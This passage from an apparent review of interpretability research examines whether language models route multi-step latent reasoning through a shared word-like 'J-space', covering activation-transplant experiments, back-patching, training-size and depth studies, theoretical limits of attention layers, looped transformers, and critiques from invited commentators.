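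In He and Wu's network with one module that read all the facts, the broadcast went almost unused, but the output component could read the workspace directly. When they zeroed the workspace at that component, the two models lost 405 correct answers between them, 298 of them on one-step questions. The workspace was helping to output words but had almost no role in passing results from one step to the next. An experimenter who removed it everywhere at once would have seen a large loss and might have taken that as evidence of a reasoning bottleneck. The J-space also helps prepare output, which is one reason the damage from ablating it is hard to interpret.

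By contrast, the models with a second connection used the workspace but answered almost as well without it. When He and Wu zeroed both connections, correct answers fell from 364 to 120 in one model and from 363 to 147 in the other. Either connection could largely make up for the loss of the other, so neither was a bottleneck by itself.

Restoring the receiver's queries also undid transplants made through the second connection alone, in 419 of the 420 changed cases. Restoring the queries therefore shows where the receiver uses the information, but not which route the information took. To find out whether a route is the only one, a researcher has to intervene on the other routes too, or make the suspected bottleneck uninformative while everything else keeps working.

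### A first attempt on a pretrained transformer

He and Wu also tried the transplant and query tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model. The model first answered a question about who owns something by giving a name, such as "Jeff". A second message then listed a locker code for each name and asked for the code of the person just named. He and Wu replaced the layer 4 internal state at the name with one from a run in which the answer was someone else.

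The output was the combined answer, the new person's code in the original list, in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. It was the donor's own answer in 11. The attention pattern, which determines which tokens the last position reads from, is the equivalent of a query here. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, restoring the original pattern in layers 20 to 27 undid the change, and installing the new pattern reproduced it. Random patterns that differed by the same amount passed both tests in only 2 of the 72.

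The test can therefore work in an ordinary transformer, at least at this spot. But the model had written the name out as text before it looked up the code, so this was a short chain of thought, not latent reasoning. Layer 4 is also near the bottom of the network, where the transplant is probably much like changing the word itself. The name was not a bottleneck either, since the model still answered 69 questions correctly, down from 100, with the name's contents averaged out. Perhaps it could work out the owner again from the earlier text.

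The strongest results come from a network of 6.9 million parameters whose designers gave it one channel, separated its facts and decided which module would answer. These results show that the method can tell the possibilities apart when the truth is known, but they are not evidence that a large transformer has such a channel. He and Wu did not test the J-space, though they call representations of this kind the natural next target.

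### The equivalent experiment on a large model

The football task can be given to a large pretrained model as it stands. The prompt would list who holds each of four objects and where each of four people is, and the model would have to answer "Where is the football?" immediately. These details would all be invented, so no memorised fact could help. Who holds the football should be independent of the locations, so that a model without access to the holder could do no better than 25% accuracy.

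The researcher would run the model on a recipient prompt and edit its shared representation at every position from the question onwards, in every layer of the band where that representation operates. They would leave the names in the list unchanged to test whether the model can use them without the shared format.

| Shared representation after the edit | If it is a bottleneck | If another route is enough |
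|---|---|---|
| From the donor prompt, where Bill holds the football | "Hospital" | "Room", at least sometimes |
| Averaged over prompts with different holders | A guess, 25% correct | "Room" |
| From a different prompt in which Jeff holds the football | "Room" | "Room" |

If the first edit led to "kitchen", the shared representation would contain the final answer. This could happen if the model had already linked the football to a location while reading the list.

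The averaged condition is decisive because it removes the shared copy of the intermediate without putting another name in its place, so any other copy can act without a conflicting one. A transplant shows only which of two conflicting copies prevails, as does the test in which Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space fixed. Averaging corresponds to switching off the channel in AFGW, except that the 25% ceiling would be a prediction here rather than a theorem.

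If the result fell between the two extremes, the researcher could estimate the share of questions on which another route was enough:

$$\text{bypass share} = \frac{a_{\text{averaged}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{intact}} - 0.25}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy. If the intact model scored 95% and the edited one 39%, the bypass share would be 0.14/0.70, or 20%. With 1,000 questions, a share above about 4% would be distinguishable from sampling error.

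A fall to 25% could also mean that the edit damaged the model in some other way. The simplest control is to add the sentence "The football is in the room" to the prompt and apply the same edit. The model then needs no intermediate result and should still answer correctly. If it doesn't, the fall in the main condition is little evidence about which route the reasoning takes. A second control would be to make edits of equal size along random directions. The researcher should also hold the final scaling factor constant and report how far each edit moves the activations from their natural range.

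Next, the researcher would find the attention heads that read the location list at the end of the question. If the transplant works by redirecting these heads from Jeff's entry to Bill's, restoring their original attention patterns should bring back "room", and installing the new patterns without the transplant should produce "hospital". Asking for the holder's age or job, with those facts also in the list, would show whether the same transplant redirects those lookups too.

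Testing facts stored in the weights requires a separate set of questions, in which the donor asks for a different attribute from the recipient. Suppose the recipient is "the capital of the country in which Mount Fuji stands" and the donor is "the currency of the country in which Mount Etna stands". The model would answer "Tokyo" if it ignored the transplant, "euro" if it relayed the donor's answer, and "Rome" if it recombined the donor's country with the recipient's request for a capital. The transplant should include only what distinguishes one country from another. If it also carried over the request for a currency, the model could reach "euro" by recombination. To rule out memorised answers, the researcher could teach the model an invented first fact, as Balesni and colleagues did with Kevin's favourite programming language.

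The result also depends on how much of the activation is counted as shared. If the edit covers too little, any part of the shared representation that the lens missed will look like a second route. If it covers the whole residual stream from the question onwards, accuracy is bound to collapse, so the result is trivial. The experiment should therefore repeat the averaged condition with edits of increasing size, from a few lens vectors to most of the stream, and plot accuracy against the fraction of the activation's variance that each edit covers. If there is a nontrivial bottleneck, accuracy should fall to 25% when the edit covers only a few per cent of the variance, but stay almost unchanged under random edits of the same size.

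## Is the limit one of capacity, depth or training?

Even if all latent reasoning had to pass through a narrow shared representation, that might not be why models get multi-step questions wrong. Depth could be the limit if a model identifies Japan in so late a layer that no later layer stores facts about capitals. Training could be the limit if the model has enough layers but too little practice at using the result of one lookup in another. Capacity could be the limit if the model finds every intermediate result in time but can't hold them all. Each explanation predicts different failures and remedies.

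| Explanation | What should cause more errors | What should repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | A longer chain of steps | More layers after the intermediate appears, without new training |
| Training | Combinations unlike those in the training data | More or better-ordered examples for the same network |
| Capacity | More independent items to hold at once, in a chain of the same length | A wider representation with the same number of layers |

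The explanations can overlap. For example, a model may run out of layers because training stored the second fact in too early a layer. Written steps protected Claude under ablation, but this result does not favour any of the three explanations, because writing the steps down should help under all of them.

### Feeding a late state back into an early layer

The best-known evidence for the depth explanation comes from older models. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model still answered correctly with either "Imagine" or the words linking the song to its performer removed.

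Patchscopes could decode the intermediate entity, such as John Lennon from the activation at "Imagine", in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. For questions that LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer appeared at the last word at layer 16.9. This is the expected order, though Liu and colleagues later found that it can reverse on longer questions.

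Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. This suggests the first step sometimes finishes too late. In two of the six models, however, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions.

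Their repair, called back-patching, gives the model another pass through layers it has already used. They recorded the activation at one token after a source layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again, and pasted that activation in at the same token after a lower target layer $\ell_t$:

$$h_{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

Suppose the activation after layer 20 represents John Lennon, but the layers that could retrieve his spouse are layers 10 to 15. If the model is run again with that activation inserted after layer 8, those layers can process it. The weights are the same in both runs, so the model learns nothing new between them.

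Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. But Biran and colleagues tried many combinations of source and target layers, up to 496 in a 32-layer model, and counted a question as corrected if any of them produced the right answer. Any single combination would correct a smaller share. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck, and pasting in activations from unrelated prompts equally often would show how many. At least in LLaMA 2 13B, though, luck alone would not explain why most successes at the last token came from moving a state from an upper layer to a low one.

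These results are good evidence that some failures happen because the facts are in the wrong layers. Training could also matter, since a model trained differently might have stored the same facts in higher layers as well. Depth probably doesn't explain every failure, because Balesni and colleagues tried to put two invented facts in the right order in Llama 3's layers, and the model still could not combine them.

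Back-patching also suggests that low and high layers encode John Lennon in a similar way, since a low layer could otherwise hardly use a state from a much higher one. But the procedure copies the whole activation, so it doesn't show whether the useful part is in the J-space. Back-patching only the J-space component would be a simple way to test this.

### How many examples and layers each step costs

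Separating the effects of depth and training requires controlling both. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* by training small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer. The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The training text included every individual fact and a sample of questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They then tested the model on questions it had not seen.

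The models could learn to answer questions with up to four steps almost perfectly, but each extra step required far more examples.

| Steps | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest training set that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | None tried | 20,000 (99.9% correct) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9% correct) | 200,000 (94.6% correct) |
| 4 | 16 million | 1 million (6.3% correct) | 2 million (100% correct) |

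Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The exact curve is uncertain because there are only three points and the training set sizes are widely spaced, but a tenfold increase per step is a reasonable summary. The number of possible questions grows faster, by a factor of 20 per step, so the share of them that the model needs to see shrinks with each step.

In the smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, the 12-layer model got only 9.2% of four-step questions right after training on 40,000 of them, but 96.4% after training on 80,000. Larger versions of GPT-2, which are wider and deeper, showed the same jump between the two training sets. A five-layer model trained on the 80,000 questions scored 95%. The 12-layer model therefore failed because it had too few training examples, not because it had too few layers or too little width.

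Depth matters once there are enough examples. Yao and colleagues took training sets that were sufficient for the 12-layer model and used them to train models with two to five layers:

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Accuracy passes 90% at three, four and five layers, so each step seems to require about one layer. These experiments were preliminary and cover only a small range.

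To find out why so many examples are necessary, Yao and colleagues limited the relations that could appear in the first two steps of a four-step question. When each of those steps always used the same relation, 20,000 examples were enough, compared with 2 million before. They conclude that the number of possible combinations matters more than the number of facts in the chain. But a model could learn two fixed steps as one, since together they always link a given person to the same other person. The easier questions may therefore have had fewer steps as well as fewer combinations.

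The order of the examples also mattered. A model trained first on two-step questions, with three-step and then four-step questions added later, needed only 100,000 four-step examples. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was about an eighth of the original 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less. Both cases used the same network, so neither depth nor capacity can explain the difference.

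### One lookup after another

Yao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier at every layer and token of the successful four-step model to identify the person reached after each step. Only the last token of the prompt consistently held information about all four people. This model therefore does its reasoning at a single position, unlike the models in *Hopping Too Late*, which tended to find the intermediate answer at the subject and the final answer at the last word.

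They then tested which of this information the model uses. For each question, they found another whose chain differed in only one of the four people. They copied the last token's activation from that question into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. If only the first person differs, the copied activation should lower this probability at layers where the model is still using that person to find the second, but not at later layers.

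The results show that the model uses the names in order. Changing the first person's name mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in progressively higher layers.

It also gives a reason to doubt the capacity explanation for simple chains. Once the model has found the second person, it no longer needs the first, so a longer chain doesn't have to take up more room at any one layer. Capacity should matter more when a question requires several results at once, such as which of four people has the oldest instructor. The chains in this study do not test that.

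### The limit of a single attention layer

People sometimes cite mathematical results on capacity as proof that transformers cannot reason in several steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves one of these results for a single attention layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and the professions of $n$ possible mothers, then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has to produce the answer at the token "John".

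The attention weights at "John" are computed before the information that the mother is Helen is available there. The information attention takes from the list of professions must therefore be enough to give the profession of any possible mother. If there are $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and distinguishing among them takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.

An attention head cannot pass on that much if the list is long. It computes a weighted average, and the part of the prompt with the professions contributes only $d$ numbers to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, where $d$ is the size of the head's output. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the layer must make errors if

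$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions. At 16 bits per number, one layer can receive 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits from the list. The right side first exceeds this at $n$ = 1,218. For $n$ = 2,000, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 14%, averaged over random lists and questions. But GPT-2 small's input holds at most 1,024 tokens, so a list long enough for the limit to apply would not fit.

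A second layer removes the problem. The first layer can bring "Helen" to John's position, and the second can use that name to look up her profession. Identifying one of 1,218 mothers takes 11 bits instead of 12,485. The single layer needs so much capacity only because it cannot read the input again. Peng and colleagues point out that the result does not extend to several layers and is really about looking up one function in a list. It would also apply to "Where was Einstein born?" if the answer had to appear at the question mark. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same argument to a single layer of a state-space model, another type of network for processing sequences.

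### Bounds for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for more than one layer without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task also chains lookups, but most steps need a second input as well as the previous result, as in finding a person's colleague in a specified year. They constructed a version that $L+1$ layers can solve with a small network, while $L$ layers fail whenever

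$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. This is an important result about how depth and width trade off as prompts grow without limit. At realistic sizes, however, it excludes nothing. With two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right side is about 1.06, and any usable network is far larger than that.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound for questions like their own, in which the relations come before the person's name. The tokens from the name onwards can learn about the relations only through the attention heads, so those heads must pass on enough information to distinguish the possible chains. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person, some set of relations requires

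$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for $k$ steps, where $d$ is now the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.18 million. The theorem would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million steps, so it can't be the reason that their trained models needed three, four and five.

Depth doesn't always have to grow in proportion to the number of steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of a token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this $k$ times. They showed that about $\log_2 k + 2$ layers are enough, even in a narrow network. All positions can find their own next jump in parallel. Another layer can then join pairs of jumps into double jumps, and the next can join those into jumps of four, so sixteen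 steps take about six layers. The transformers they trained on the task needed about as many layers as the theory predicts. Their proof that much shallower networks cannot do the task depends on a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing.

This method needs the links to be in the prompt, where all positions can be processed in parallel. If the facts were stored in the weights, the model would have to compute the result of applying two relations to every possible person before identifying the person in the question. That may be why Yao and colleagues' model made one lookup at a time. Their depth experiments can't distinguish linear from logarithmic growth in the required depth, because the two predictions differ by at most about one layer for two to four steps.

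$H(d+1)p$ counts every bit that the heads can move, in whatever direction they write it, so none of these bounds is specific to the J-space. To derive a J-space limit from them, one would have to show that the relevant information can't travel outside the J-space, and then measure how many bits the J-space can carry. Even then, a simple chain would probably fit, because identifying one intermediate out of a million possibilities takes 20 bits, and a free choice of 25 lens vectors could in principle carry about 330.

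### Layers that run more than once

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times in one forward pass, which adds depth without storing more facts or widening the residual stream. It therefore does systematically what back-patching does manually. *DiscoLoop* (2026) explains that the first loop can find the intermediate result and the second can look it up among the same stored facts.

Experiments with looped models, which gain depth by reusing their layers, suggest that extra depth helps a great deal but that a model still has to learn how to use it. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped models trained from scratch could combine facts that they had never had to combine in training, while ordinary transformers struggled. Running more loops also let the looped models answer questions with more steps than any in their training, although too many loops made the answers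 worse. *DiscoLoop*, however, describes existing looped models as slow to train and imperfect on facts that appeared in training only separately.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares the J-space of two looped models with that of an ordinary transformer. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times and was trained to predict well at the end of every loop. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, runs two opening layers, then a core of four layers 16 times, then two closing layers. It feeds the encoded input back into the core at every repetition. The ordinary transformer, Qwen 3.6 27B, runs each of its 64 layers once.

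Ouro's lens readings suggest that harder questions need more depth. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top reading by the end of the first loop. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot", the first loop showed only words such as "footwear", and "Italy" appeared in the second. Huginn wrongly answered the euro to a similar riddle about the currency before 2002, and "Italy" hardly appeared at any depth.

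Wang and Reid then ran eleven families of tests based on those of Gurnee and colleagues. Most alter activations, but some change the prompt and only read the activations.

| Test | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept that the model is about to name; new concept in top five answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Inject an unrelated concept; model names it first | Never | 31% | Never |
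| Topic readable when told to focus on it / with no instruction / when told to suppress it | 38% / 7% / 7% | 77% / 39% / 26% | 28% / 15% / 19% |
| Name a category and ask for an absent example; example readable | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Swap the intermediate of a two-hop question; answer follows | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Swap one item across several questions (the reuse test); answer follows | 42% | 38% | 13% |
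| Increase in readability of a passage's language when the task needs it (scale from 0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Line length readable when asked for / when not | 9% / 0% | 100% / 9% | 9% / 9% |
| Change in a blended input needed to switch readings (0.8 means no sharpening) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Words from a list readable at once | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Concept readable during a second silent task | 6 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 7 of 21 |

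Swaps worked in all three models, but no model did best on everything. Huginn scored low on questions with an intermediate partly because it is less able to answer two-hop questions in the first place. Without any intervention, it answered only 25 of the 90 correctly, compared with 57 for Qwen. Differences between the models are also hard to attribute to looping, because the models differ in size and training.

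The word counts are poor evidence of limited capacity. Reading the same activations a different way raised Ouro's count from 2.4 to 4.9, and the largest model had the lowest count with either method. Wang and Reid conclude that they measured what the lens could detect rather than how much the models could hold in memory.

### When later loops restore the answer

An early edit in a looped model can lose its effect in later loops. In the reuse test, Wang and Reid swapped one item for another in Ouro, either in all of loops two, three and four or in only one of them. The table gives successes out of 48 for each category.

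| Loops with the swap | Countries | Months | Animals | Number words | All 192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 21% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 25% |

Swapping in loop 3 alone succeeded on 29% of trials. When the loop 2 swap failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops evidently recomputed part of the original result. No loop follows loop 4, so the swap there must fail for another reason. The original answer was already in first place by then, and the swap wasn't strong enough to displace it.

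This effect comes almost entirely from months and animals. For countries, a swap in the second loop worked almost as well as one in all three, so the later loops did little to undo it. The original item was also written in the prompt, where a later loop could read it again. If the intermediate were unstated, the model would have to repeat the first step to recover it, which looping makes possible because the same layers run again.

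Removing a concept gives a similar result. When Wang and Reid removed the original item's direction in Ouro's second loop, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed it in the second, third and fourth loops, 30 did. But when they removed the ten directions that best matched the activation, in the second loop alone, only 6 answers stayed correct. Removing ten random token directions in all three loops left 37 correct, though this control probably removed less of the activation, as in the ablations of Claude. Later loops can apparently restore a single missing concept but not everything the J-space held.

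Huginn recomputes its results for a different reason. The lens found the same concepts in it through all 16 repetitions because the model keeps rebuilding its state from the input, though this can look like storage. When Wang and Reid cut off the input that Huginn receives at each repetition, starting halfway through, the answer immediately became unreadable. When they instead replaced this input with that of a prompt that differed in one word, the final answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even if they made the replacement only for the last few repetitions.

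In a looped model, a result can pass through the J-space in the second loop even if that loop isn't necessary, because a later loop can produce the result again. Showing that a result passes through the J-space therefore doesn't show that the J-space is the only route. A test of that has to cover every remaining loop and rule out copies of the result outside the J-space.

Ordinary transformers may do some of this too, since a later layer can return to the subject token and repeat a lookup if it stores the right fact. Back-patching suggests that the upper layers of older models often don't store it. A lack of depth could therefore make one early result indispensable. A model with more usable depth might reason better while depending less on any single copy of an intermediate result.

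## Could the method or the training objective explain the result?

Most of the evidence that Claude reasons through a shared representation comes from a single lens. This lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model outputs, so it may be unsurprising that changing those directions changes the answer. Training on words could also push a model's internal representations towards word-like directions even if the model had no central store. And components might use the same directions as a common format but still communicate in pairs rather than through a central store.

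### Directions chosen for their effect on words

Part of a swap's effect follows from how the lens works. The lens vector $v_8$ is the direction that raises the score of "8" fastest on average. In one particular text $x$, some other direction $g_8(x)$ does this best. Leaving aside the model's final rescaling, a small change $\delta$ to the activation changes the score by

$$\Delta\text{score}_8 \approx g_8(x)\cdot\delta = v_8\cdot\delta + \big(g_8(x) - v_8\big)\cdot\delta.$$

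The lens vector $v_8$ is the average of $g_8(x)$, so for a fixed $\delta$ the last term averages to zero over the texts used to fit the lens. The method guarantees only the term $v_8\cdot\delta$. When a researcher swaps "spider" for "ant", that term depends on how much the two animals' vectors overlap with the vector for "8". If neither overlaps with it, any effect on the answer must come from what the model does with "spider" in that question.

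The selection objection is therefore strongest where the model outputs the swapped word itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that some relationship between the lens and verbal report is expected by construction. When the model thought of an item and then named it, swapping lens vectors worked on 88% of trials, and changing the J-space part of the item's representation had far more effect than changing the rest. Gurnee and colleagues scaled the two changes to the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap. Selection could explain some of it, because directions chosen for their effect on words should affect words more than the rest of the representation does.

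The timing of the model's answer in the injected-thought test is harder to explain this way. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model named the injected "lightning" when it had to state what it had detected, and not earlier in its reply. The lens guarantees that "lightning" becomes more likely at some point on average, but not this timing.

The objection is easier to answer for reasoning, because overlap with the final answer can't produce the results seen there. Swapping the animal and swapping the number of legs took effect at different depths, and swapping in 63 led to 70 or 133 depending on where it entered the sum. Edits to that sum also worked along directions that didn't come from the lens.

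The objection still applies to comparisons of influence. In one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two other researchers on AI consciousness point out that we should expect the lens to find vectors with large internal effects, even if each vector has its effects in a different way. The remainder in the split-probe test is then as weak a comparison as random directions. A fairer comparison would use directions chosen for their effect on the next few layers, regardless of their effect on the output. If many of those directions carried intermediate results and lay outside the J-space, the J-space would be only the part of a larger store that is easy to put into words.

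Butlin and colleagues call that hypothetical store the W-space. It might have a single direction for "dog", where the vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", and it might distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on. An experiment on the J-space would then miss parts of the W-space and include material from outside it.

### Whether the account could fail

Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who questioned the three-part division of layers, makes a broader criticism in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, where his essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. Hoel describes the lens as a measure of reportability, spread over many contexts. In his view, Anthropic dropped most of the traditional requirements for a global workspace and kept those that naturally accompany reportability,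 such as internal reasoning and generalisation. He argues that a theory based on report alone would be scientifically trivial.

Hoel also offers more modest explanations of particular results. The abrupt switch between blended countries may show only that a model commits to one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt. Broadcast may mean only that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information. The J-space as a whole might be a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output, which starts at some layer and then accumulates.

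This objection has force against claims about consciousness. If a researcher infers consciousness from reports and also predicts it from a measure of reportability, the two will tend to agree whether or not the theory is true. The claim about reasoning rests instead on whether replacing an intermediate result changes the answer to the one the replacement implies. That test can fail, and it did for number words. There is also evidence against the accumulation reading. Replacing 21 in the three-step sum worked around layer 71 and stopped working in later layers. If the J-space were only output under construction, the replacement should have worked better and better towards the top of the network.

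If a task counts as automatic because the model can still do it after the J-space is ablated, then it is still partly circular to claim that flexible reasoning uses the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. Researchers could avoid this by classifying a set of tasks and publishing the list before they run the ablation.

### Training on words

Pretraining adjusts every weight in a language model according to its effect on the probabilities of output tokens. A component that detects Japan could therefore learn to write along the output direction for "Japan" simply because this is a direct way to make the word more likely. If thousands of unrelated components did the same for other words, a lens would find word-like directions throughout the network even if none of them were part of a central store.

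Nanda argues that the same training objective would instead produce a shared format. Components that write a concept and components that read it have to use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. On a single text, training may reinforce a fairly arbitrary one. But if these directions point even slightly towards the one for the concept's name, that shared part adds up over many texts while the rest mostly cancels out. Suppose each update adds 0.1 units along the name's direction and 1 unit in a random direction. After 10,000 updates, the part along the name's direction would total 1,000 units and the random part only about 100.

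On Nanda's account, shared representations resemble words because the output vocabulary gives the components something to converge on. This assumes that sharing is useful. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it would be useful because a model can write an intermediate result once, in a common format that many processes can read. Both accounts predict word-like directions, but they differ about intermediate results that the model has no reason to output. The model had no reason to output "repeat" or "switch" in the A/B example, so that example favours Nanda's account.

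Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test whether a model reasons through representations of things it might say. If it does, changing what it would say should change its behaviour even when it leaves those things unsaid. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original contexts without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new J-space contents largely undid the improvement. Nanda considers this weak support for the main claims, because several theories of how language models work could have suggested the same technique. The experiment also concerns behaviour, and a principle can influence a reply without being an intermediate step in a calculation.

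If the output vocabulary sets the format, models with different outputs should have different formats. A network trained to output chess moves, for example, should share information along directions tied to moves. Nanda warns that extensively training a language model to reason in vectors instead of written steps could move its representations away from directions that correspond to human language. Such a model would distinguish between the two accounts. If its components still share a format, a direction found on one task should redirect the answers on others, even though it no longer matches any word. If word-likeness was only a by-product of producing words, there may be no such direction to find.

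Vision-language models take images as input but still output words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the Jacobian lens to the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. In a kitchen scene, the lens returned "banana" and "apple" for the image patches over the fruit. The lens traces each patch's effect through the rest of the model to the vocabulary, so it would return words whatever format the encoder used, and this result doesn't show that the encoder's format is word-like.

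Huang and Wang's training experiment is more informative. They joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model through a small new network, and trained only the new network to predict captions. Concepts in the images became readable early in training, but the object a question asked about did not reliably rank above the others in the image until later. A concept's being readable is therefore not enough for the model to use it flexibly. However, the language model was frozen, so any mechanism for selecting among objects must have existed from the start, and the new network only had to learn to supply input the mechanism could use.

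### Shared directions without a shared store

Butlin and colleagues distinguish a privileged set of representations from a privileged stream. A set requires only that some representations are available for report and reasoning. In a stream, common mechanisms also govern what enters it and what effects its contents have. They find strong evidence for the set but are not fully convinced of the stream. To illustrate a set without a stream, they imagine that some representations are accessible because arithmetic needs them and others because creative writing does, and that the two groups hardly affect each other.

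A transformer would need some extra mechanism to restrict a representation in a shared format to particular components, because every later component at the same position can read whatever is written to the residual stream. For example, a component could respond to the representation of "Japan" only when another direction is also active, or an attention head could copy that representation to a position where only one component uses it.

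Another possibility is that the common format is partly an artefact of averaging. Suppose the components that recall capitals, currencies and languages each read the country along a direction of their own. The lens averages over texts of all these kinds, so its vector for "Japan" would lie between the private directions. Take $n$ such directions at right angles to one another and equally represented in the average, and let the model write "Japan" with strength $c$ along only the one that the question requires. A swap with "Italy" then leaves the relevant component reading

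$$\text{Japan: } c\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \text{Italy: } \frac{c}{n}.$$

If the model uses one shared direction, the swap replaces Japan completely. With two private directions, the countries tie, and with three or more, Japan remains stronger, so the answer shouldn't change. In the reuse test, country swaps at normal strength usually succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with many private directions. This calculation is approximate because real swaps cover several layers. It also doesn't apply if the model writes to all the private directions at once, but those directions would then act as one shared format. Private directions could explain why swaps often failed for months and animals, but so could weak or inaccurate lens vectors.

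Research on how models separate contexts provides further evidence for a common mechanism. A flower can be red in reality but purple in a portrait, and a model has to keep the two apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report that a language model uses one format to do this for paintings, beliefs, memories and hypothetical situations. They call this format a router over a value slot. The finding is evidence against a separate mechanism for each kind of context, but if the format has several slots, the model could still be using several stores.

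A common format also doesn't ensure that every component can use a fact the model holds. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates a model's judgement into encoding, where the text's cues enter the representation, and readout, where that representation becomes an answer. Researchers test encoding by training a simple detector on the activations, but a model can pass this test and still answer wrongly. The line-length and grammar tasks show something similar for the J-space, since Claude used those properties without any readable label and produced the label only when the question required it. Two components could therefore each hold the same fact in a format the other can't read.

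The clearest sign of a common store would be unrelated contents competing for room or depending on the same machinery. The broadcast heads may be such machinery, but Butlin and colleagues find the evidence from them inconclusive because the scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. One test would be to remove the heads that best copy countries. If animals and numbers also stopped reaching later positions, the contents would share a route. If only countries did, the model would have separate channels. These channels could all use the J-space's directions, as the route claim requires, without sharing a capacity limit. In He and Wu's small networks, modules can also pass intermediate results over a second connection without using the broadcast.

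### Capacity and competition

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the neural version of global workspace theory, address this question in another invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*. They find several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, and several differences. They accept that J-space contents are globally available during flexible reasoning, that many circuits read and write them, that routine processing happens elsewhere, and that the J-space has limited capacity.

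Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation concerns ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of one content into the workspace while others are shut out. The first draft of Anthropic's study did not establish ignition, and they proposed two tests for it. One is to show a model images at gradually increasing contrast and see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. The other is to make the model hold two concepts at once and look for interference. They take later experiments with blended countries and with two silent tasks to indicate a capacity limit, but say it is unclear how closely that limit resembles the human one.

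Dehaene and Naccache also question the figure of 25 active concepts, which is well above the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. After the later analyses, they put the true content at one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, and suggest that it may be best to think of this content as a single state of mind. But this estimate comes from what the lens could read while the model went through lists of words. The real number could be higher if the W-space includes concepts without a one-word name.

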